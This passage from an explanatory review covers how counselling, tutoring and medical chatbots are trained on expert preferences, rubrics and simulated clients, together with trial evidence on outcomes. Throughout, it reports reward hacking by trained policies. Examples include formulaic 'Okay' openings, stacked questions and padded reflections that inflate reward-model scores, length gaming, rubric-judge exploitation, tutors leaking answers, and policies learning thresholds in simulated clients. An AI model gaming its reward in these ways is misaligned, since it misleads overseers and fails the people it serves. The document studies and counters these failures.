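- a menu of options for where to take the conversation
- an explanation of the science behind an exercise, which the client hadn't asked for
- a claim about what the client had just realised.

Over 90% of replies had at least one of the 20 faults the team eventually catalogued, and the average reply had more than four.

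### How reflection becomes a mannerism

In one published example, a client talks about old friends. The client still speaks to one of them now and then, but says that the conversations aren't the same and that "We're different people now".

The hacked policy's reply is about 160 words long. It begins with "Okay" and a double-sided reflection that the client is "holding two things at once", the love and the memories but also the fact that both friends have changed. It then reminds the client of something they said earlier, explains that relationships support their mood, and says the real question is what kind of connection would fit them now. It summarises the client's life as a mother in a new place, then asks whether they can explore that question.

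Almost every part of this reply would suit some moment in a session. Together, the parts leave the client little to do, because they supply an interpretation of the loss, a judgement about what matters and a solution. A counsellor who answered every message this way would seem to be following a script.

The policy trained with Baldo and colleagues' remedy answered in 34 words. It said that the client couldn't go back to who the two friends had been, and asked what was most missing from their conversations now. A MITI coder could credit either reply with at most one reflection and one question, so the two replies' MITI counts might barely differ.

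The reward model probably learned these habits from good replies. Psychologists may well have preferred replies that acknowledged the client, reflected what they had said and then asked a question. But each comparison covers only one moment in a conversation, so the data can't show that an opening that works once becomes irritating when it appears in most replies.

### Writing penalties during training

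Baldo and colleagues left the reward model as it was and subtracted penalties from its score. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent replies and their reward-model scores. Labels mark which replies scored above the average for their conversation.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for faults in the higher-scoring replies, since training already discourages the others. It can add one penalty at a time, with a title and a short description. It must find the fault in replies to at least two different conversations, and another check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
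3. A smaller model checks every new reply against all the active penalties. Each fault takes 0.5 off the reward.
4. If none of the replies sampled at a step shows a fault, its penalty is dropped. It can return if the fault does.

Suppose a reply like the 160-word one scores 1.6 and a short reply scores 0.9. Without penalties, training favours the long reply. If the judge finds three faults in the long reply and none in the short one, the long reply's reward falls to 0.1 and training favours the short one.

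GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it, but the method can only respond to faults after they appear. The word "okay" spread as fast as before until a penalty explicitly covered it. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training.

With penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The average reward-model score late in training was 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without them. This small drop suggests that the mannerisms were a convenient way to score highly but not the only one.

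### Two fixes that failed

The policy may have hacked the reward because it trained on single replies. Given the earlier replies, the reward model might lower the score of a reply that opened with "Okay" if the last three had done the same. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy write up to four replies in a row to a simulated client. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average became the reward. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Stacked questions and option menus also returned. Adding penalties again kept the MindEval score high.

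The team also tried to correct the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies from earlier training, each matching a high-scoring reply that had triggered no penalty with a reply to the same conversation that had triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so samples, retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy, but the decline happened again.

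Baldo and colleagues describe the new policy's faults as mostly different from the old ones. The new faults included ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night.", praising the client's remarks as "really useful", and asking what the client had noticed during an exercise they hadn't yet tried. But at least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, including those against stacked questions, long restatements and unrequested explanations, so retraining seems not to have removed all the old faults.

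The formula from Aouad and colleagues may explain why more data helped so little. Going from 30,000 to 45,000 comparisons raises the limit on quality by only 2% to 3%, if between 1% and 100% of possible replies suit a given message. Comparisons that target known faults should help more, because the formula assumes that nobody knows in advance where the reward model errs.

The old reward model and the penalty judge chose the new pairs without psychologists, so the new reward model could inherit any error they shared. Psychologists might have corrected more errors by comparing the hacked replies directly. The experiment shows that retraining on automatically chosen pairs fails, but it does not show whether new expert rankings would work.

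### How strong is the evidence?

The penalties and MindEval have similar aims, and three of the five people who developed the penalties also helped to create MindEval. GLM 5.2's instructions listed padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults, and one of MindEval's five scores covers much the same things. That score accounts for about half of the penalties' benefit. The other four scores also rose, by 0.19 to 0.35, which is harder to explain by this overlap.

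GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations. To check whether the result depended on the choice of judge, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations.

| Judge | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.06 |

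This makes it unlikely that the decline is specific to one judge. All three judges could still share a bias, and they assessed conversations with the same simulated patients. The psychologists who reviewed MindEval's patients for Pombal and colleagues found that the patients opened up too quickly and accepted suggestions too readily. Real clients might react worse to a 160-word reply or leave.

Pombal and colleagues also compared MindEval's usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four psychologists. In 67% of comparisons between two systems that had talked to the same patient, the judge favoured the same system as the psychologists' average. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time. The judge is about as reliable as another psychologist. That isn't very reliable for a single conversation, but it can be enough for an average over many. Nobody has reported the same check for GLM 5.2.

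The team's second experiment, on creative writing, is reassuring because it used a public reward model and a benchmark that others had designed. Without penalties, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic". The score ended at 60.5 with penalties.

These results are good evidence that the policy hacked its reward model and that penalties helped. They are weaker evidence that the final policy is a better counsellor, because there was one training run per condition and the published results include no clinicians' ratings of the replies.

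Some of the penalised habits may be good practice. One penalty covers tentative openings such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark", but a complex reflection is a guess, and the tentative wording makes that clear. Another covers "if you're up for it", which gives the client a chance to refuse. A third discourages elaborate reflections, and a judge could easily apply it to an ordinary complex reflection. However, the psychologists in Pombal and colleagues' study complained about long replies, and one warned that offering four options could paralyse someone with severe depression.

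The penalties also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations, so a response could lose several half-points for one short explanation. A few clinicians could review the 20 short descriptions in perhaps an hour and might catch both problems.

### Would a reward model that reasons be safer?

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative one for training a 32-billion-parameter AI companion. The generative model produced reasoning about what the user needed, then a judgement of whether the companion's reply was better than a reference reply.

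The scalar reward model was more accurate than the generative one on held-out pairs (98.0% against 93.3%), but within a few steps the policy hacked it by producing replies of the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data had usually been longer, and the scalar model had learned to reward length itself. With the generative model, the reward rose steadily without replies becoming much longer.

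The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generative model's reasoning, because that model also compared each reply with a reference and gave only pass-or-fail rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried both safeguards with the scalar model. A reference delayed hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and pass-or-fail rewards also delayed it. Neither prevented it, so the generative model's reasoning may have made a difference. However, the run with the generative model also had an extra reward for sounding human, which could have discouraged very long replies.

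Reasoning alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. The same team trained two generative judges of whether a reply sounded human, but gave only one of them the conversation. The judge without the conversation was slightly more accurate on the main test (90.8% against 89.5%) and detected far more of the strange replies that other models had misjudged (91% against 31%). But during training, the policy learned to get high scores from it with natural-sounding sentences that made no sense in context, so only the judge with the conversation was usable.

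### Hacking a rubric

Instead of using a preference model, developers can have a judge model check each reply against a rubric. According to *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), systems for emotional support increasingly do this, usually with the same rubric at every turn. A rubric states explicitly what is being rewarded, but policies can hack it in two ways.

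Models trained on an AI judge's scores can exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the three stronger models all rejected a growing share of the criteria that it had only recently begun to mark as met. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Typical mistakes by the judge were accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting something that the answer only implied.

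A policy can also get worse while truly meeting the rubric's criteria. With the better judge, the three strong models preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but much less concise (−2.91) and less factually correct (−0.85). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% covered errors and things to avoid.

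A counselling rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because it is much harder to list everything a good counsellor leaves out than to list what a reply should include. If the rubric asks for a reflection, an open question, an affirmation and respect for the client's choice, a policy could put all four in every reply.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a simple defence: ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. They left out the same criteria for all replies to a prompt. Without this defence, the training judge's score on a medical test rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. They note that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make the two curves diverge. Sword Health's curves support the same inference,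 unless a judge's bias changes as the policy changes.

Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply. For the largest medical model, the peak rose only from 31.2% to 31.5%, so stopping training at the peak would have worked almost as well. Sword Health's penalties raised the peak from 3.69 to 3.92, which stopping early couldn't have achieved.

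Stopping training early is still the defence that takes the least effort, and clinicians could help decide when to stop. Rating 50 replies at each of 10 checkpoints would take 500 judgements, far fewer than Sword Health's reward model needed.

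## From one reply to a session and a client's recovery

Clinicians who rank replies judge one message at a time, but people go to counselling to get better. A developer could train a counsellor model towards any of three targets:

| Target | Who can judge it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that experts prefer | a clinician comparing replies | immediately |
| A session that follows a treatment well | a trained coder with a rating scale | after the session |
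| A client who gets better | the client, on a symptom questionnaire, compared with people who had no treatment | weeks or months later |

Success at one target only roughly predicts success at the next. In the studies that Magill and colleagues pooled, what clients said in sessions explained less than 4% of the variation in their later behaviour.

### Good replies, poor session

Suppose the client who drinks to sleep describes a row with their partner, and the model reflects how hurt they felt. They say they are exhausted, and the model reflects how long they have been coping alone. They mention opening a bottle at nine to calm down, and the model says it makes sense to want some relief. A clinician might prefer each reply to a lecture or a list of tips. But after 20 minutes the client has heard only validation, and the model hasn't asked about the drinking.

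A clinician who could see the whole conversation might object by the fifth validating reply, but could express that objection in a ranking only if one of the candidate replies does something other than validate.

Small general models do seem to counsel like this. *TherapyGym* says its untrained 4-billion-parameter model often defaults to general validation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model gave it 0.58 for interpersonal effectiveness and 0.43 for understanding, but 0.03 for strategy for change and 0 for setting an agenda. In one example, a patient wonders whether keeping everything at a distance is making them more isolated. The untrained model replies that loneliness is understandable and that healing takes time. After training on whole sessions, the model asks whether the patient would try sitting with someone called Ivan for five minutes that week without talking.

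Evaluators can also judge replies and plans separately. In *PSY-STEP* (2026), a project on counselling models that plan ahead, evaluators chose the better next reply in one task and the better strategy for the next stage of counselling in another.

### Judging a reply within six sessions

*PRMB* tests whether reward models can judge a reply in the context of a course of therapy. It uses 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. Some come from textbooks and the American Psychological Association's website, and others from a synthetic dataset, so not all the "counsellors" are human. At each of 13,893 points in these cases, the reward model gets a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest messages. It must then pick the original counsellor's reply over either one or four alternatives in which a language model has planted a subtle mistake.

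The mistakes cover 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as not being listened to by the therapist, being judged by them, or losing hope. The three practitioners who checked 200 of the pairs all made the same choice in 84% of them, and the majority choice matched the benchmark's label in 96%.

The 16 models tested did much less well, especially with four flawed replies to reject. These are some of the results:

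| Model | Beats one flawed reply | Beats all four |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted (lowest overall) | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |

Much of the gap between the columns arises because winning all four comparisons is harder than winning one, though *PRMB* treats it as a sign that tests on pairs overestimate reward models. A model that won each comparison 86.5% of the time, independently, would win all four only 56% of the time. The best reward model won all four 67% of the time.

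It's also unclear how much a long history adds to the difficulty. Most of the models had more trouble in the middle and later sessions, but the best one's average accuracy rose from 75.8% early in treatment to 81.2% late in treatment. The six leading models recognised therapist misbehaviour more often (in 85.8% of pairs) than negative effects of the treatment, such as lost motivation (79.4%).

A high rank on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model would produce better counselling. The researchers had reward models choose the best of 16 replies to each message, then measured how closely the chosen replies resembled the reference counsellor's in meaning and wording. The benchmark's ranking of the models correlated at 0.70 with their ranking on this test, compared with 0.63 for a general benchmark. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were compared, too few for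 that difference to mean much. The test is also partly circular, because the benchmark itself scores models on whether they prefer the reference counsellor's replies. A good reply can differ from the reference, and even choosing the best reply every time wouldn't show that the six sessions worked.

### Which reply earned the score?

Suppose a developer instead rewards whole sessions. A counsellor model gives five replies, and the session scores above average even though the fourth reply was a lecture. Ordinary GRPO makes all five replies more likely, including the lecture. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over enough sessions the error should correct itself, because lectures will turn up more often in sessions that go badly, but the judge may have to score a great many sessions first.

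Comparing several replies at every turn of a session would solve this problem, but the client's next message depends on the reply, so two sessions with the same client usually diverge after the first exchange. Following four alternatives at each of 15 turns would take more than a billion conversations.

*TherapyGym* gives every reply in a session the same credit, regardless of how much each one contributed. Its reward is based on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which CBT supervisors use to rate therapists from 0 to 6 on 11 skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores each ten-message conversation, and GRPO compares four conversations with the same simulated patient. The team expanded 106 patient profiles into 13,093 to have enough patients for training.

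Two licensed CBT practitioners rated 116 conversations to check the judge's scores. An early preprint reports 1,270 of their ratings, and the revised paper reports 993. The judge's scores correlated with the practitioners' scores at 0.56 on average, close to the reliability of 0.59 that human raters reached in the original study of the scale. The team left two skills out of the reward because the practitioners agreed too little about them. One was guided discovery, which means helping patients draw their own conclusions. Many CBT therapists would consider this skill central, but training doesn't directly reward it.

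Training with the reward did improve skills beyond validation. Experts' ratings for focusing on the patient's key thoughts and behaviours rose from 0.13 to 0.67. But a skilled session can still be unsafe. When *TherapyGym* removed the safety penalty, the trained model's score for understanding was higher (0.87, against 0.77 with the penalty), but it failed to address a crisis in 70% of test conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty.

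Choosing a stronger model may help more than this training. The judge gave the trained model an average of 0.59, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.76 and 0.83 without the training. Those averages include the two omitted skills, so the comparison is approximate. Even these larger models scored about 0.35 for setting an agenda, which suggests that it is still worth training models to structure a session.

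### Rewarding each step

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, give each reply its own reward, based on how much it changes a simulated user's state. Three numbers describe what the user still needs: to feel understood, to receive comfort, and to gain the confidence to move forward. All three are zero when the needs are met. After each reply, a judge model updates the numbers, and the reward is the fall in their distance from zero:

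reward = old distance − new distance, where distance = √(x² + y² + z²).

Suppose a user needs 0 for understanding, 4 for comfort and 3 for moving forward. The distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the need for comfort reduces the distance to 3, so its reward is 2. If another comforting reply leaves the distance at 3, its reward is 0, so the model can't keep gaining reward by repeating validation.

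Some good replies help only later. An open question might earn a reward of 0 now but lead to an answer that lets the next reply earn 2. MICA therefore also adds up the rewards that follow, reducing each by 5% for every turn of delay, which gives the question a credit of 1.9. It compares this total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations, because totals tended to rise as conversations went on. Immediate rewards showed no such trend, so MICA compares them across all turns. It gives the two comparisons equal weight.

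The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on EMPA, a test with simulated users.

| Training method | EMPA score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.7 |
| GRPO, one total per conversation | 28.2 |
| A reward for each turn, without later rewards | 50.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 |

All three training methods used the same underlying rewards and number of conversations, so this is good evidence that assigning credit to each turn helps. It is weaker evidence of better emotional support, because *MICA* built its training environment from EMPA itself, and the same model gained only 1.3 and 2.7 points on two outside tests of emotional intelligence.

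### Changing what counts

Both methods keep the same criteria throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* presents CARE, which writes a new rubric at every turn. One model reads the conversation so far, sets weights for understanding, comfort and help with moving forward, and writes specific criteria for each. Another model scores the policy's possible replies against that rubric.

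The rubric writer was trained first on 1,500 machine-written examples, then on about 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. Before the training on human preferences, it gave understanding the most weight throughout the conversation. Afterwards, it gave comfort the most weight early on and understanding the most from about turn eight. Helping the user move forward remained a minor part of most rubrics, so the client who drinks to sleep might feel well understood without addressing the drinking.

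Replacing MICA's reward with CARE's raised EMPA scores for the same 7-billion-parameter model, but by very different amounts depending on the judge:

| Judge | MICA's reward | CARE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 37 |

All three judges favour CARE, but only two of them make it look close to solving the task.

CARE also offers some evidence that preferences about single replies can improve whole conversations, at least simulated ones. On another test, the policy scored 28 when the rubric writer was trained only on the machine-written examples and 91 when it was also trained on human preferences. The gain is surprisingly large, given that the rubrics favoured the humans' choice in only 59% of held-out pairs, up from 48%. Part of it may come from rubrics that happen to suit the simulator. Fifteen people with backgrounds in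 psychology also preferred CARE's replies, choosing them in 51.5% of cases where they had a preference, compared with about 24% for each of two rivals. They compared single replies, so their choices don't show that the sessions were better.

### Can a simulated client stand in for a real one?

All three methods depend on simulated clients, because a policy in training may need thousands of sessions and its early attempts could harm real people. *ChatThero* (2025), an addiction counsellor trained with imitation and then DPO, also uses them to measure success. Its simulated patients reached a successful outcome after 26% of the available turns, compared with 54% when GPT-4o was the counsellor. This may reflect better counselling, or the model may have learned what these particular patients give in to.

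*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* shows how easily simulated clients can give in. The researchers extracted 83 client profiles from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot, and GPT-5.2 played each client in two ways. Ordinary simulated clients had their whole profile from the start. Clients in the team's stricter simulator, Evoke-Sim, revealed their reasons for and against quitting only when the counsellor asked about them appropriately, and could end the session if it went badly.

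Three counsellors, also GPT-5.2, talked to both kinds of client. The table shows how often the client committed to change after discussing next steps.

| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated clients | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be persuasive and confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Given an MI prompt | 94% | 23% |
| Given an MI prompt and live information about the client's state | 100% | 99% |

Rewarding a policy for commitments from the ordinary clients would do little to discourage confrontation, because good MI succeeded only five percentage points more often than confrontation. The clients' compliance also inflated one of the judge's MITI scores. The judge gave the confrontational counsellor 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk with ordinary clients, but 1.06 with Evoke-Sim. The counsellor's partnership score stayed at about 1 with both, so scoring the counsellor's behaviour as well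 as the client's progress would have exposed the problem.

Evoke-Sim separates the counsellors much better, but partly by design. Its rules make clients refuse or defend smoking when a counsellor departs from MI, so the 0% result isn't evidence that real smokers would respond that way. The 99% result also calls for caution, because that counsellor received the same signals Evoke-Sim uses to choose the client's next move, and real clients don't provide them. A policy could learn to infer these signals through trial and error. For example, Evoke-Sim lets a client discuss next steps once recent change talk sufficiently outweighs sustain talk. A policy could learn to ask for reasons to quit until the client passes that threshold, then ask for a commitment, whether or not the conversation makes sense to a human.

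Simulated clients also make things up. A judge model found invented facts in 55% of messages from the ordinary simulated clients and 47% of those from Evoke-Sim's clients, compared with 7% of those from real smokers. If a simulated client invents a reason to quit, the counsellor may get credit for drawing it out.

Testing a policy on a different simulator from the one used in training would catch some of these tricks, though two simulators can share weaknesses. Sword Health's policy returned to several of its old mannerisms even when trained on conversations with a simulated client.

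### Do clients get better?

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot had encouraging results, but it didn't test preference training. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms among the 106 people who used Therabot. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that users' eating disorder symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list after four weeks, and that the advantage remained at the eight-week follow-up.

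The same review says that more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining Therabot. They most likely wrote and edited dialogues for the model to imitate, which would be training on expert examples rather than expert preferences. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the explanations that Heinz and colleagues offer for Therabot's success: its basis in established therapies, its constant availability and the natural conversation that generative AI allows. Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show which of these helped, or whether clients improved because they expected help. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* therefore calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with an active alternative.

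*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that assigned 147 people who weren't in psychiatric treatment to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. Compared with using neither, the therapy chatbot reduced scores on the main depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users. The groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a modest difference. The therapy chatbot also relied on prompts and a specialised design, so the trial tested specialisation in general, not preference training.

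A benefit of this size doesn't require a modern language model. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in which depression fell more among students who used Woebot for two weeks than among those who only received information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations. The trials involved different people and comparisons, so we can't use their effects to rank the chatbots, but a positive result alone doesn't show that preference training caused the benefit.

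No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of expert-preference training on clients, though Woebot's developers have isolated another component. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week, double-blind trial in which 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 used a rules-based version. Developers could test expert-preference training in a similar way by giving everyone the same app and base model, and randomly varying whether the model was trained on experts' preferences.

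The trial would need to be large. If chatbots reduce depression by about 0.45 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, one stage of training might add 0.2 at most. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each group, nearly four times as many people in total as the Therabot trial.

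## The same method in teaching and medical consultation

Tutors and doctors also hold back direct answers. A tutor who states the solution leaves the student nothing to work out, and a doctor who names a disease after the first complaint has skipped the questions that might rule it out. But the outcomes of these conversations are much easier to check than a client's recovery. A student can try another problem straight away, and the developer of a simulated patient knows the right diagnosis. If training works better in teaching and medicine than in counselling, it may be because outcomes are easier to check.

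### How Google trained LearnLM

LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching. Schools and education companies had described good tutoring to Google in such different ways that no single definition could cover them all. According to *LearnLM* (2024), the developers therefore began each training conversation with an instruction about how to teach, such as not to reveal the answer. Raters judged how well the model's replies followed the instruction, and a reward model was trained on their judgements. Raters with different ideas of good teaching can then agree, because they judge replies against the same instruction. Developers of counselling models could try giving similar instructions about boundaries, the subject on which psychiatrists agreed least.

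Google calls these people raters, so they may not have been teachers, but experienced tutors did evaluate LearnLM. Some played students in 49 scenarios and others reviewed the transcripts. On a scale where 0% means no preference, the reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google had adapted, by 13%. The tutors who played students had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Better teaching may be easier to notice in a transcript than as a student, which is a reason to be wary of using students' ratings as a reward. One of the tutors who played students found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed an answer.

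### Rewarding right answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutoring model without any human judgements. The model tutored a simulated student on a maths problem, which the student then attempted several times. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if judge models flagged the tutoring for leaking the answer or for poor teaching.

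Suppose the student gets 95% of attempts right after a tutor states the answer and 60% after a tutor gives hints. Without a penalty, training favours stating the answer. A penalty of 0.75 for stating the answer cuts the reward for doing so from 0.95 to 0.20, below the 0.60 for giving hints, so training favours hints.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
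|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Right answers, penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Right answers, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Rewarded for the judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The student could see the whole conversation while answering, so a tutor could earn the reward by supplying an answer to copy. The policy learned to do this even though the answers were trivial to check. When trained on the judges' approval alone, the tutor leaked little but helped the student less than it had before training. Combining the rewards gave better results than the original model on both measures. LearnLM leaked least, but the student's success barely rose. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too strict about withholding answers, which fits the role-player's complaint.

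*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) also concludes that a reward for learning is the right objective but not enough by itself. Whether that reward favours teaching over telling depends on how the developer measures learning, and the paper recommends rewarding what people can do on their own.

A tutor can also raise a student's success by asking easier questions. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected candidate replies from crowdworkers playing tutors and from three language models. A model predicted whether the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly, and GPT-4o scored the teaching. The team weighted the two scores equally, used them to form preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained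 model's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the crowdworkers'.

In one example, a student calculating the profit on strawberries had forgotten to subtract their cost. GPT-4o explained the cost and asked again for the total profit. The trained model asked the student to divide $50 by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 59% to 84%. That may be a sensible first step, but the reward would be just as high if the student never understood profit.

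How well the reward works also depends on the simulated student. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors on the quality of the move that a simulated student chose after reading the tutor's advice. Competitive players rated the advice blind and gave higher marks to the tutor trained with a purpose-built student simulator than to the one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Training used the same measure of move quality for both tutors, so the difference came from how the simulated students responded to advice.

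### Side effects of training tutors

In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored whole maths tutoring conversations on eight qualities, including guidance, emotional support and not leaking the answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but lengthened the conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After the team refined the rewards and penalised extra rounds, the score rose to 92.9 and the conversations fell to 6.9 rounds. Experienced teachers, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the final tutor to the original model 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor, much as general models beat specialised counselling models in the tournament of 12 models.

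DPO can have side effects too. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) built 29,390 preference pairs by having GPT-5 respond to a student's mistake and GPT-4.1 make one aspect of the response worse, for example by revealing the solution. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate good tutoring, then applied DPO. GPT-5 checked the replies for factual errors, including false claims about the student's work.

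| Student's solution | Error-free replies after imitation | After DPO too |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 24% | 25% |
| Correct | 61% | 41% |

All the preference pairs came from incorrect solutions, so the model probably learned to expect a mistake and then found one in correct work. When the prompt stated whether the student was right, DPO improved the overall figure from 56% to 58%. A counsellor trained only on moments when clients resist change could similarly treat an ordinary remark as resistance.

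### Did real students learn more?

Real students have learned more with AI tutors, but the trials can't show that preference training was the reason. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. Pupils outside the tutoring group received written hints.

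| Help received | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|
| LearnLM, supervised | 66.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 60.7% |
| Written hints | 56.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no advantage. The supervisors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed. Their most common reason for editing (44% of edits) was pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on, but were asked to dig deeper. The trial therefore tested LearnLM with a human correcting its most common fault. It also had no group using ordinary Gemini with the same prompt, so it couldn't show what the special training added.

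Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in classrooms with ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49). Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. LearnLM's teaching abilities, which Google had by then added to Gemini, could have contributed to the gain, but so could the teachers, who planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led discussions.

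Such gains may not require special training. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced gains within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, which the researchers counted as equivalent. The AI tutors seem to have been general models.

The clearest benefit of reinforcement learning for real students came from using it to choose exercises rather than to word replies. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a five-month high-school trial in which an algorithm adapted the difficulty of practice problems to each student. These students did better on an unaided final exam than those given a fixed sequence of problems.

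### Learning to ask a patient questions

In medicine, physicians have contributed more directly to training, but mostly to training models to answer. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging a model's reply. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) says that 262 physicians developed the criteria. Developers have since used physicians' criteria as rewards:

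- *RubricsTree* (2026) trained on a part of HealthBench that keeps only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies. This resembles the proposal to average clinicians' judgements only where they agree.
- *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had the model grade its own replies against HealthBench's criteria and left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That removes two common safeguards against reward hacking.
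- *ClinAlign* (2026) compared rubrics drafted by a machine with versions that doctors had edited. Training on the drafts already worked well, and training on the edited versions worked better.

*ClinAlign* is useful because it measures what the experts added, which counselling studies seldom do. However, a reward for a single reply can't fully train history-taking. A model can earn credit on HealthBench for asking a question, but the patient never answers it, so the score can't reflect whether the question was useful.

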